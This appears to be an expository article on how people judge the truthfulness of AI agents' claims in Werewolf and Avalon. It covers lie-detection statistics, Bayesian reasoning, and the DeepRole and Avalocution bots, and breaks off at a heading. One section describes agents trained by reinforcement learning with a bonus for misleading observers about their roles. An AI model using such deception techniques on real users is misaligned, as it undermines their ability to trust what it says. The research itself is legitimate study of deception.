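# How people judge the truthfulness of AI agents' statements in deception games

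## Hidden-role games and the measurement of belief

In a hidden-role game, each player has a secret role or allegiance that the others try to infer. Werewolf (also called Mafia) and Avalon are social deduction games, a type of hidden-role game in which public talk and votes largely decide who wins and some players can hardly win without lying. AI agents, which are programs that choose moves, make statements, or do both, now play these games too. Most recent agents speak through a language model, an AI system trained to produce text. Their claims may be true, mistaken or deliberately false, so a human player who hears an agent accuse somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

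To study how people decide whether to believe a statement, a researcher needs to know what was true, what the speaker believed and how the listener judged the statement. Hidden-role games provide some of this information without extra measurement, but less than one might expect.

### Werewolf and Avalon

Dmitry Davidoff created Mafia, also known as Werewolf, in 1986 while he was a psychology student at Moscow State University. Each player secretly receives a role at the start. A few are werewolves, who learn who the other werewolves are, and the rest are villagers, who learn only their own role. Play alternates between night, when the werewolves secretly pick a player to eliminate, and day, when the remaining players argue about who the werewolves might be and vote somebody out. The villagers win once they have removed every werewolf, and the werewolves usually win when they match the villagers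 in number.

Many versions add villagers with special powers, such as a seer, who learns one player's allegiance each night. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed twelve-player games between language models, in which four werewolves faced four ordinary villagers, a seer, a witch, a hunter and a guard. A seer who has found a werewolf has reason to tell the other players. But any werewolf can also claim to be the seer, and the villagers then have two inspection reports and no direct way to check either.

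Avalon, a 2012 game by Don Eskridge for five to ten players, replaces the killing with sabotage. A loyal majority, the resistance, faces a minority of spies who know one another. The players attempt up to five missions (called quests in some versions). For each mission, a leader proposes a team, the players argue about it, and everyone votes publicly on whether to send it. The members of an approved team then vote in secret on the mission, and a spy among them can make it fail. The spies win if three missions fail.

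The resistance does not win outright after three successful missions, because of two special roles. Merlin is on the loyal side and knows who the spies are. The Assassin is a spy who guesses which player is Merlin after the third success, and the spies win if the guess is correct. So Merlin cannot simply name the spies. *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance* (West and Fendt, 2025) describes Merlin as using indirect communication instead, which suggests a meaning without stating it. For example, "I'm not sure what I think about this pick" is an indirect way to say "I hate this pick." Ordinary loyal players also have a reason to speak indirectly, since the real Merlin is harder to identify when several players could be Merlin.

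An ordinary villager in Werewolf has no private information, so the other players can judge the villager's accusation only by the argument for it. In Avalon, West and Fendt point out, even a completely illogical opinion deserves some credence because the speaker might be Merlin, who does have private information. Ignoring badly argued claims is therefore sensible in Werewolf, but an Avalon player who does so may miss the best information in the game.

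Hidden-role games suit research on deception because the rules permit lying, so researchers don't have to persuade participants to lie, and because the end of the game reveals every role. Written chat also leaves a complete record. *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes twenty games played in a browser by groups of six people, four good and two evil, who had fixed speaking turns and no other way to communicate. The dataset includes the players' beliefs about one another's roles, recorded during play. The games produced 2,384 utterances, or about 119 per game, which is enough for a player to contradict something said three missions earlier.

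### Truth, sincerity, side and acceptance

What the final reveal establishes is which side each player was on. It is tempting to read everything else off that, and many analyses do, treating whatever the werewolves or spies said as deception and whatever the others said as honest. Four different facts about a statement then collapse into one:

- whether the statement is true;
- whether the speaker believes it;
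- which side the speaker is on;
- whether the listener accepts it.

Suppose Anna is a werewolf, and Ben, Clara and David are ordinary villagers. Anna says that David is not a werewolf, which is true, and she knows it because she knows who all the werewolves are. Ben says that Clara is a werewolf, which he believes but is false. The others already distrust Anna, so they dismiss her statement, but they believe Ben and vote Clara out. They have misjudged the truth of both statements, but they have not caught or missed a lie, because nobody told one. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the listener will believe it. An analyst who classified the statements by the speaker's side would have labelled Anna's deceptive and Ben's honest.

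A statement can also be true but insincere. If Anna makes up the claim that a certain villager is the seer, she is lying even if that villager happens to be the seer.

Cui and colleagues compare how ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers talk, leaving out the special roles. They state that they did not verify whether any utterance was true or false, so their findings describe habits of speech associated with a role. In their Avalon data, Stepputtis and colleagues label every player's remarks for persuasion strategies, but only the evil players' remarks for deception. This is a reasonable way to reduce the labeling work, but it misses deception by Merlin, a loyal player who must hide what he knows.

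Researchers usually measure sincerity by asking the speaker. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) studied Diplomacy, a negotiation game in which players make and break alliances, and distinguished the lies that senders admitted to from perceived lies, the messages that recipients marked as lies. Comparing the two sets of labels showed that they overlapped in only five of 2,276 messages between humans.

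Players in Avalon report their beliefs about roles, which are a poor measure of whether they believe a particular statement. A listener can be sure that Anna is a werewolf and still accept what she says about David, perhaps reasoning that she wants to gain trust by telling a truth that does her little harm. A listener can also think a claim is a shrewd thing for the speaker to say without believing it. The cleanest measure is to ask listeners whether the particular statement is true or false, or how likely it is to be true.

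### How well people detect lies

Since at least 1941, psychologists have asked people to judge whether others are lying outside games. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the standard summary of this research, is a meta-analysis that statistically pools results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 41 people each judged 16 messages, each from a different stranger and a little under a minute long. The judges had no lie detector or training and could not look anything up. On average, they classified 54% of messages correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance.

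Judges recognised about 61% of the truths but only about 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe the messages. They called roughly 56% of messages true, although in nearly all the studies exactly half were. This tendency to judge statements true more often than they are true is called truth bias.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine sets out truth-default theory in *Deception and Deception Detection*. According to the theory, people presume that others are honest until something prompts them to doubt it. This usually serves them well because most communication is honest most of the time, but it lets an occasional lie succeed. People detect lies only slightly better than chance, and Levine attributes that small margin to a few transparent liars who usually give themselves away. Most other people lie competently, and listeners judge them by how honest they look, which has little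 to do with how honest they are. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) pooled 153 samples and found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of .59), so honest players who argue clumsily may be taken for liars.

According to Levine, people in everyday life discover most lies afterwards, from evidence or a confession. Games sometimes provide such evidence. In Avalon, for example, when a two-person mission fails, a loyal player on it knows that the other player is a spy, whatever they say.

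The 54% figure has held up. Levine and a co-author still use it as the human benchmark in work from August 2026, and the main later revision, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), returns to the same meta-analysis to examine truth bias and the effect of showing judges equal numbers of lies and truths. It is less clear how well the figure applies to Werewolf players, because Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which sender and judge knew each other and studies in which senders played an imagined person in an imagined situation. Also, only about 12% of their groups of judges had a special incentive to be accurate, whereas a villager who guesses wrong may lose the game.

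Players also know from the start that somebody is lying, so they have little reason to presume honesty. In ordinary experiments, suspicion makes people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths. These effects roughly cancel, so wariness alone should not be expected to improve players' judgement. Using typed chat instead of talking face to face probably matters less than one would think. In the meta-analysis, judges who read transcripts separated lies from truths about as well as judges who could see and hear the speaker, and better than judges who had only silent video. They were, however, more likely to call a statement a lie than judges who had full recordings.

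### Sensitivity, response bias and base rate

The percentage of statements a listener judges correctly depends on both how well the listener can tell lies from truths and how readily the listener says "lie". Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study perception and memory, measures the two separately. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024) explain how to apply it to lie detection in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*. In this model, each statement gives the listener some internal degree of evidence that it is false. Lies produce more of this evidence than truths on average, but the two ranges overlap. The listener says "lie" whenever the evidence passes a personal threshold.

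Two proportions describe the result. The hit rate, H, is the share of lies that the listener calls lies. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of truths that the listener calls lies. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between them on a transformed scale:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the listener calls lies and truths "lie" equally often and so cannot tell them apart. Response bias is the height of the threshold, and the usual measure of it is the criterion:

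c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c marks a listener who is reluctant to say "lie", a negative one a listener who says it freely.

*A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023), a computational notebook, analyzes judgments from 106 people, who each judged 20 lies and 20 truths. One judge labeled 9 of the lies and 2 of the truths as lies. That gives a hit rate (H) of 0.45 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.10, so d′ = −0.13 − (−1.28), or about 1.16, with c = 0.70, which indicates caution about calling a statement a lie. This judge missed more than half the lies but was still good at telling lies from truths, because 9 of the 11 statements they labeled as lies were lies. Another judge labeled 6 of the lies and 6 of the truths as lies, which gives a d′ of zero.

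The average rates in Bond and DePaulo give a d′ of about 0.23 by the same formula, close to their mean of 0.24 across individual samples. They also found that samples of judges who caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths (a correlation of −.53), so the studies differed mostly in where people set the threshold.

Language models show the same split when they judge statements in place of people. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements under the guidance of seven theories of deception. The choice of theory affected how suspicious the models were much more than how well they told lies from truths. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% under the worst theory to 58.8% under the best, while the share of statements the models called true ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%.

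The remaining factor is the base rate, the share of all statements that are lies. Most laboratory studies fix it at one half, but games do not, and when lies are rare, a listener can have high accuracy without being good at detecting them. In an invented game with 200 statements, 10 of them lies, two listeners mark the statements they believe are lies.

| | Listener A | Listener B |
|---|---|---|
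| Lies marked as lies (of 10) | 1 | 8 |
| Truths marked as lies (of 190) | 19 | 38 |
| Hit rate | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Correct verdicts (of 200) | 172 (86%) | 160 (80%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0 | 1.68 |
| Criterion, c | 1.28 | 0 |

Listener A scores higher than Listener B but has no ability to detect lies. A marks one statement in ten as a lie, and would have done as well by choosing them at random. A third listener who believed every statement would score 95%. Listener B catches eight out of ten lies but has the lowest score of the three. If half of the 200 statements had been lies and both A and B had kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, A would have scored 50% and B 80%.

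Levine calls the arithmetic behind this the Park–Levine probability model. Overall accuracy equals accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. With the averages from the meta-analysis, people would be right about 60% of the time if one statement in ten were a lie, and about 49% of the time if nine in ten were, even though their ability to spot lies stayed the same.

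Listener B marked 46 statements as lies, but 38 of them were true. When lies are rare, most of the statements a listener perceives as lies are honest, even if the listener is fairly discerning. The number of times people accuse an AI agent of lying is therefore a poor measure of how often it lied.

Measures of bias can also disagree. Listener A called 90% of the statements true when 95% were, which makes A slightly too suspicious by simple counting but extremely reluctant to say "lie" by the criterion. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* found the same kind of disagreement in real data when it reanalysed 14 experiments with 32,776 judgements. Percentage correct and sensitivity rose and fell together almost perfectly, while the two measures of bias diverged. The paper recommends reporting both kinds of figure.

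All these formulas work for any two classes of statement. A researcher can compute d′ for lies against sincere statements, false statements against true ones, or werewolves' statements against villagers'. The three values measure different abilities, and the last measures how well people spot werewolves.

If a listener catches every lie, or none, z has no finite value and d′ is undefined. This happens easily when a game contains only three or four lies. Researchers then either drop the case, which loses precision, or apply a correction that distorts the estimate. Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend fitting all the individual verdicts with one statistical model that accounts separately for differences between judges and between speakers. Differences between speakers matter because some people seem dishonest whatever they say, and a handful of them can produce a result by themselves. An experiment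 with a single AI agent can't measure these differences, even if a hundred people judge it.

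## Strategic sense and the credibility of a claim

Perceived strategic sense is how far a listener thinks that making a statement serves the speaker's goal in the game. A listener can judge this separately from whether they believe the statement. For example, a werewolf who falsely claims to be the seer may be making the best move available, while Merlin in Avalon would be making a terrible move if he openly and truthfully named the spies.

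The two judgements are still connected, because a speaker's possible reasons for making a claim bear on whether to believe it. Probability theory gives the exact connection.

### The updating rule

Suppose a listener wants to know whether a speaker has an honest role, such as villager, or a deceptive one, such as werewolf. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives:

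posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement | honest role) / P(statement | deceptive role)

The prior odds are the chance, before the statement, that the speaker's role is honest divided by the chance that it is deceptive. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the statement. P(statement | honest role) is the probability that a player with an honest role would make the statement at this point in the game.

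The strength of a remark as evidence depends only on the ratio of the probability that a villager would make it to the probability that a werewolf would. If 90% of villagers and 90% of werewolves would say "let's think before we vote", the ratio is 1 and the remark should not change the listener's belief about the speaker, however wise it is. An odd remark that 5% of villagers and 1% of werewolves would make is unlikely from either, but it turns even odds that the speaker is a villager into five to one, a probability of 0.83.

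A claim that is equally useful to both roles should therefore not change listeners' beliefs about the speaker's role, provided that players say what is useful to them. Beginners often don't, and if inexperienced werewolves overlook a good lie that experienced ones would tell, the same claim is stronger evidence of honesty when a beginner makes it.

The rule also works for the content of a claim, with "the claim is true" and "the claim is false" in place of the two roles. The listener then has to estimate how likely the speaker would be to make the claim in each case. This calculation is easy to confuse with the one about the speaker's role, and the two can give different answers.

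### Ann, Carlos and David

Five-player Avalon has two spies. Ann is an ordinary loyal player, so both spies are among Carlos, David, Beth and Emil. These four form six possible pairs of spies, and at the start Ann has no reason to favour any pair. David and Carlos are each absent from three of the six pairs, so each has a 0.50 chance of being loyal.

Carlos now says "David is resistance", meaning that David is loyal. The table gives invented probabilities that Carlos would say this in each situation.

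| Spies among Carlos and David | Number of pairs | Chance that Carlos says it | Pairs × chance | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Only David | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Only Carlos | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.9. The situations in which David is loyal contribute 1.0 of that, so his chance of being loyal rises from 0.50 to about 0.53. The situations in which Carlos is loyal contribute 0.8, so his chance falls to about 0.42. Ann should therefore believe Carlos's claim slightly more than before, but trust Carlos less.

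This happens because Carlos is more likely to vouch for David if Carlos is a spy (an average chance of 0.37) than if Carlos is loyal (0.27). A spy may want a fellow spy on the mission, or may want to win over a loyal player. But Carlos is also slightly more likely to vouch for David when David is loyal (0.33) than when David is a spy (0.30).

The claim's effect on David's chance depends heavily on what Ann already believes about Carlos. It would raise the chance from 0.33 to 0.50 if she knew that Carlos was loyal, but lower it from 0.67 to 0.55 if she knew that he was a spy.

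In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) simulated agents that talk about one another's honesty. Each agent uses the messages it receives to revise its opinion of the speaker, the agent being discussed, or both. Agents distrust messages that differ from what they already believe, so liars send their victims a slightly altered version of the victims' own opinions.

### Two readings of a sensible claim

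Ann may notice that Carlos's claim was clever. She could take that as a sign that he has followed the votes closely and knows what he is talking about, and believe him more. Or she could reason that the claim is clever because it is just what a spy needs her to think, and believe him less. The finding that people associate deception with incompetence suggests that many listeners would react the first way.

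*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) asked 626 American adults to imagine somebody recommending a credit card, a house or a medical treatment. In the credit card story, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. They believed the recommendation less when the bonus was larger, but this effect was weaker when they thought the adviser cared about them.

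In a second experiment, with 555 people, the adviser and the listener instead split the bonus equally, and the other two stories aligned the two parties' interests in similar ways. Larger rewards for the adviser now made people believe the advice more.

A model that Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, had introduced earlier predicts both results. It treats the speaker as choosing advice according to a weighted sum of two rewards:

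λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

Here λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a fully benevolent one. The listener works backwards from the advice to what the speaker must have known. If a selfish speaker earns $1,000 from the recommendation, the money is enough to explain it, so the listener has little reason to think the card is good. If the listener shares the money, the same bonus is a reason to want the card. The model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgements at between .94 and .99 across the stories in both experiments. In the first experiment, simply subtracting the incentive from the speaker's benevolence fitted the judgements as well, so that experiment alone would have been weak evidence for the model. In the second experiment, the predictions from subtraction went in the opposite direction to the judgements.

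Participants in the second experiment were told how the rewards were linked and corrected if they got this wrong, and 83 who failed to understand it were excluded. In Avalon, Ann doesn't know how her rewards are linked to Carlos's, because his gain is her gain if he is loyal and her loss if he is a spy. Judging that Carlos said something smart therefore doesn't tell her whether to believe him. She also has to ask how smart the statement would be for a loyal Carlos and how smart for a spy. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) used worked examples to teach language models to take these steps separately. The model first works out what another player's action would be worth to that player in each possible hidden state, then compares the values to decide which state is likely.

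When a speaker has an obvious motive to lie or to tell the truth, but not both, that motive can be a far better guide to honesty than the speaker's manner. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), 32 students described a school course they liked or disliked. Half could leave at once if they lied but had to watch a clock for another 15 minutes if they told the truth, and the other half had the reverse incentive. All 32 chose to leave at once. Judges who saw only the speaker's instructions classified 97% of the descriptions correctly, against 58% for judges who saw only the description. Silent video of the speakers was useless on its own (51%), yet adding it to the instructions cut accuracy from 97% to 76%, as judges turned from the motive to the speakers' faces. The experiment was designed to make motive a perfect clue, whereas in Avalon a loyal player and a spy often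 have equally good reasons to say the same thing.

People can also ignore a speaker's motive entirely. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), senders with an incentive chose more false messages and fitted their messages to the receiver's political party, but receivers did not change their ratings of the senders' truthfulness or their predictions of what senders would do. Language models have a related weakness as listeners. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that they discount advice from speakers with a stake in it sensibly in simple stories but much less reliably in real advertisements. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found that they follow bad advice even though they can recognise it as bad.

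A listener can also ask what the speaker could have said instead. A weak argument for a conclusion can make people doubt it, since a committed advocate would have used a better one if there were any. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models this with a listener who suspects an agenda and discounts the evidence accordingly. If Carlos's only argument for David is that he "seems relaxed", Ann may reasonably conclude that Carlos has nothing else. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) simulated listeners facing speakers who never lie but choose which truths to tell. Listeners who assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them learned quickly from helpful speakers but were easily misled by the others. Those who allowed for bias learned more slowly but ended up closer to the truth.

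### When costless statements can inform

Avalon's rules don't punish false statements, and players can seldom check a statement on the spot. Economists call this kind of communication "cheap talk." Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from it. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

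Suppose the sender knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, but the sender wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. If the receiver took exact figures at face value, the sender would add 0.1 to each, so the receiver cannot trust them. Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the sender says "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for numbers above it, and the receiver guesses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the number is exactly 0.3, the sender wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, and so has no preference between the two words. With any other number, the sender does best by choosing the true word. As the conflict of interest grows, the sender can credibly convey less, and once the sender wants the guess to be 0.25 or more too high, no message is informative.

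If sender and receiver want the same thing, complete honesty can be credible. *Lecture 4*, a set of economics course slides by Wolitzky (2024), explains that if their interests are strictly opposed, talk cannot improve the outcome for either of them. Talk also conveys nothing when the sender wants the same reaction whatever the facts. An example is "I am loyal", since every Avalon player wants the loyal side to believe it. There is also always an equilibrium, a situation neither party can improve on alone, in which the sender's words are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them. So even when the speaker has every reason to be honest, honest talk works only if listeners expect it to be informative.

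Werewolf with no seer or other special villager comes close to the hopeless case. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that the villagers in their version of the game can do no better than eliminate players at random. The werewolves can pretend to be villagers by following any plan the villagers adopt for talking and voting, until they hold a majority. Every statement then has a ratio of 1 in the updating rule. Real villagers may still learn something from talk, but only because real werewolves imitate them imperfectly.

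Without a detective, the equivalent of a seer, a werewolf team has a fair chance of winning if its size is around the square root of the number of players. With a single detective in the game, the team must be a fixed fraction of all the players to have a fair chance, which is far more in a large game. This analysis assumes that players can vote anonymously and send each other secret messages, neither of which ordinary Werewolf allows.

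### Why loyal players also mislead

In Avalon, Merlin has private knowledge but must speak in front of everyone. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can destroy the credibility a speaker would have with the first alone, an effect they call subversion. Their example is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it. In their model, honest public talk is possible only if the speaker's gain from one audience knowing the truth is at least as large as the loss from the other knowing it.

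Merlin's position is similar. He could speak plainly if only the loyal players were listening, but the Assassin also hears what he says in public. So he may hint, keep quiet about spies he could expose, or even vouch for one, and other loyal players may bluff to protect him.

This complicates the updating rule, because an honest role no longer implies honest statements. In the example, a loyal Carlos vouched for David with probability 0.4 if David was loyal and 0.2 if David was a spy. Suppose instead that a loyal Carlos is so anxious to hide what he knows, or to seem to know something, that he vouches for David with probability 0.4 either way. David's chance of being loyal then falls from 0.50 to about 0.43, and Carlos's rises to about 0.52. This change reverses both of Ann's conclusions, so her estimate of how often loyal players bluff matters as much as her estimate of how often spies lie.

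### Agents trained to hide their roles

The rule for seeing through deception can also help a deceiver choose what to do. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained computer agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In their game, *Rescue the General*, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier tries to find and shoot him, and one green soldier cuts down trees. Blue soldiers don't know who their teammates are, and moving the general takes two of them. The agents can only move and shoot, not speak, and they see only what is near them.

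In half of the eight training runs, the red agent earned a bonus for misleading the others. The bonus was −log ρ, where:

ρ = P(action | true role) / P(action)

The denominator averages over all the roles the agent might have, weighted by an observer's current beliefs. When ρ is below 1, the action makes a rational observer less confident of the agent's true role, which benefits the agent. To estimate ρ, the agent had to predict what the others thought it would do in each role.

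At the end of training, blue agents gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.707 when facing ordinary opponents and 0.617 when facing opponents trained to deceive. An agent that knew only its own role and the size of each team would have scored 0.659, so the deceived agents did worse than if they had seen nothing of the game. Watching the game cannot, on average, hurt an observer who puts correct probabilities into the updating rule, so a real drop below 0.659 would mean that the blue agents had misjudged how red behaves. The evidence for such a drop is weak because there were only four runs on each side. The 95% confidence intervals were ±0.08 for the deceived agents and ±0.07 for the others, so they overlap and both include 0.659. The experiment also tested no people, and its agents deceived through their movements rather than through statements.

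Deception also improved red's results only slightly. On a scale from −10 for a loss to 10 for a win, red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, so it still lost most of the time. Red agents without the bonus did not learn to deceive. The green agent did learn to deceive, although it was neutral and had no bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pass itself off as green, and that green then had to avoid looking green so that blue would not shoot it.

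## Avalon bots that voice calculated suspicions

DeepRole, an agent that researchers at MIT and Harvard built in 2019, plays five-player Avalon well without writing messages or using those that other players write. West and Fendt's program Avalocution turns DeepRole's probabilities into short remarks such as "David is resistance", which human players can believe or reject. Each remark can be traced back to the probability that produced it, which is rare among agents that talk.

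### How DeepRole works out who the spies are

Five-player Avalon has Merlin, two ordinary loyal players, the Assassin and one other spy. There are five choices for Merlin, then four for the Assassin and three for the other spy, which makes 60 possible role assignments. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepRole keeps a probability for each assignment, starting at 1/60.

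After every proposal, vote and mission, DeepRole revises these probabilities with Bayes' rule. To estimate how likely a spy, Merlin or any other role would be to make each move, it assumes that everyone plays by its own strategy. It computes that strategy by counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that simulates play repeatedly and shifts probability towards the actions that would have led to better results. Neural networks trained on DeepRole's games against itself estimate the value of positions too far ahead to simulate.

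DeepRole also rules out any assignment that contradicts the record. If a two-person mission fails, at least one of the two must be a spy, so every assignment in which both are loyal gets a probability of zero. West and Fendt call the resulting 60 probabilities the public perspective. They reflect what an outsider could infer from the visible moves, without using anyone's private knowledge.

### Winning without speech

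Serrino and colleagues put DeepRole on ProAvalon, a website where people play Avalon, and collected 2,189 games that mixed people and bots. The people knew which players were bots and could chat freely. To measure how much DeepRole helped its side, the researchers compared how often the fifth player won when that player was DeepRole and when it was a person.

| Other four players | DeepRole as fifth player | Person as fifth player |
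|---|---|---|
| Four DeepRole agents | 46.9% (7,500 games) | 38.8% (1,451 games) |
| Four people | 60.0% (80 games) | 48.1% (1,675 games) |

The second row matters more here, because the four people could talk to one another and the bot could not join in. DeepRole still won more often than a human fifth player, but its 60% win rate comes from only 80 games, and its lead of 12 percentage points is about twice the standard error. The lead is 11 points on the loyal side and 8 on the spy side, and neither figure is clearly distinguishable from chance. These games are decent evidence that being unable to talk did not severely handicap DeepRole, and weaker evidence that it is a better teammate than a person. The lead in the first row is statistically much more certain, but the person in those games played with four bots and so lost any advantage people usually get from talking.

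DeepRole's probabilities also show how much can be inferred from the moves alone. When it played on the loyal side with four people, the probability it gave to the true pair of spies rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded. Games where three missions failed were often lost because DeepRole had drawn the wrong conclusion. Its estimates also improved when it only watched five people play, with the information a loyal player would have.

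Talk may still matter in Avalon. The people in these games could chat, and their votes may have reflected what they learned from it, so DeepRole could have benefited from conversations it never read. In *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games*, a 2019 MIT news article, the researchers suggested letting the bot call players good or bad in simple text tied to its probabilities, which is roughly what Avalocution does.

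### From probabilities to sentences

Avalocution runs at the start of each picking phase, when a leader proposes a team, and at the start of each voting phase. Every bot has the same chance of speaking, and that chance rises as missions fail.

The program first gives each bot a private perspective by taking the public perspective, setting the probability of every assignment in which that bot is a spy to zero, and scaling up the rest so that they add up to 1. For example, a bot named Carlos is a spy in 24 of the 60 assignments, which leaves 36. David is loyal in 18 of those 36, so at the start of the game Carlos's private perspective gives David a 50% chance of being loyal, compared with 60% in the public one. An ordinary loyal player, who knows only their own role, would reason the same way.

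West and Fendt wrote about 100 sentence templates, which yield more than 1,000 possible utterances once the program fills in the names. They labeled each template by hand with the belief and the level of confidence it conveys. Some templates can take an intensifier such as "for sure", and some need an addressee. In a five-player game, "X is resistance" gives Carlos eight possible sentences, because there are four other players to name and each sentence can be plain or intensified. "I know you're a spy" gives four, one for each player Carlos might address, and "this pick has no spies" gives one.

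The program then discards sentences in three steps:

1. It drops those that make no sense at that point in the game. For example, "why repick?" requires that the leader has just proposed the same team again.
2. It drops those that convey more confidence than the speaker's private perspective supports.
3. It drops those of which the speaker is 100% confident. If Carlos and Erin go on a two-person mission that fails, Carlos will not call Erin a spy, because that already follows from Carlos's implied claim to be loyal.

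In the paper's main example, Carlos's private perspective gives David a 91% chance of being loyal. "David is resistance" conveys 90% confidence, so it passes. "David is resistance for sure" conveys 93%, so it fails. (The paper's list of sample templates gives 85% for the plain sentence instead of 90%, but it passes either way.)

The program scores the surviving sentences on two quantities. One is the confidence surplus, which is the speaker's actual confidence minus the confidence the sentence conveys; smaller is better. When Carlos is 91% confident, "David is resistance" has a surplus of one point. If he were 95% confident, both the plain sentence and the version with "for sure" would pass, with surpluses of five and two points respectively, so the program would favour the stronger wording on this measure.

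The other quantity, the conveyed difference, measures how far a sentence departs from the average of what the bot has conveyed before. Favoring larger differences discourages bots from repeating themselves and makes them quick to take back a claim that the probabilities no longer support. The program then picks a sentence at random, with higher-scoring sentences more likely to be chosen.

### Indirect speech without hints

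Avalocution uses its confidence figures to produce both direct utterances and indirect ones, which only suggest their meaning. A bot needs 90% confidence that a team has no spies to say "This pick has no spies," but only 30% to say "wow, interesting pick." Bots therefore tend to speak more directly when they are more confident.

That is a reasonable imitation of how uncertain people talk, but Merlin has to hint despite being certain. West and Fendt acknowledge that their bots cannot measure how direct a sentence is or choose to be indirect when they are confident.

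Hinting this way is hard for language models too. In *SNEAK*, Avsian and Heck (2026) asked people and nine language models to write a short message that someone who knew a secret word would recognise but that would not reveal the word to anyone else. People scored 59 out of 100 on a measure combining the two aims, and the best model scored 35 with ordinary prompting.

### What a spy's sentence is worth

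Avalocution computes a bot's private perspective the same way for every role. DeepRole uses a spy's knowledge to choose its proposals, votes and mission cards, but the program that writes the sentences doesn't use that knowledge, so bots playing as spies or Merlin talk as ordinary loyal players would.

Because the program has just set the probability of every assignment in which the speaker is a spy to zero, a spy's remarks come from a list of possibilities that cannot include the true assignment. The following invented figures show how badly this can mislead a listener. Suppose Carlos and David have supported each other's teams all game, so an outsider strongly suspects them of being the two spies.

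| Who the spies are | Public perspective | Carlos's private perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos and David | 40% | 0% |
| Carlos and somebody else | 10% | 0% |
| David and somebody else | 4.5% | 9% |
| Neither Carlos nor David | 45.5% | 91% |

From Carlos's private perspective, David has a 91% chance of being loyal, so "David is resistance" passes the filter. That figure is correct if Carlos is loyal, but if Carlos is a spy, David's chance of being loyal is only 10 in 50, or 20%. Carlos would be equally likely to say the sentence in either case.

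So, in the updating rule from the previous section, the ratio for the speaker's role is exactly 1. Somebody who already knew the public perspective would put David's chance of being loyal at 55.5% both before and after the remark. Most people can't do DeepRole's arithmetic in their heads, so they can learn something from the remark about what the votes and missions imply. But they should take it to mean only that David is very probably loyal if Carlos is. A listener who ignores this condition will trust David far too much whenever Carlos is a spy.

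When a spy bot falsely says "David is resistance", the sentence is better described as a false statement that may happen to benefit the bot's side than as a lie. The part of DeepRole that chooses moves has the information that David is a spy, but no step in the program selects the sentence because it is false or because a loyal player might believe it. A spy bot also accuses its partner if the public record points that way, so its statements don't always help the spies. West and Fendt attribute the vague remarks of Merlin and the spies to "a feigned lack of confidence", but the procedure has no step that feigns it.

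Language models that speak for a character often reveal things the character could not know. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found that giving a model only what the character observes prevents this. Avalocution also prevents it, by keeping roles out of the speech program, so a spy bot cannot reveal who its partner is.

The same barrier keeps an Avalocution bot playing Merlin from putting Merlin's knowledge into words, so it can help its side only through proposals and votes. Players usually have reason to heed a badly argued opinion in Avalon because the speaker might be Merlin, but that reason doesn't apply to these bots. A human Assassin will also find no signs of Merlin in the bots' remarks and has to study their moves instead.

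### The survey

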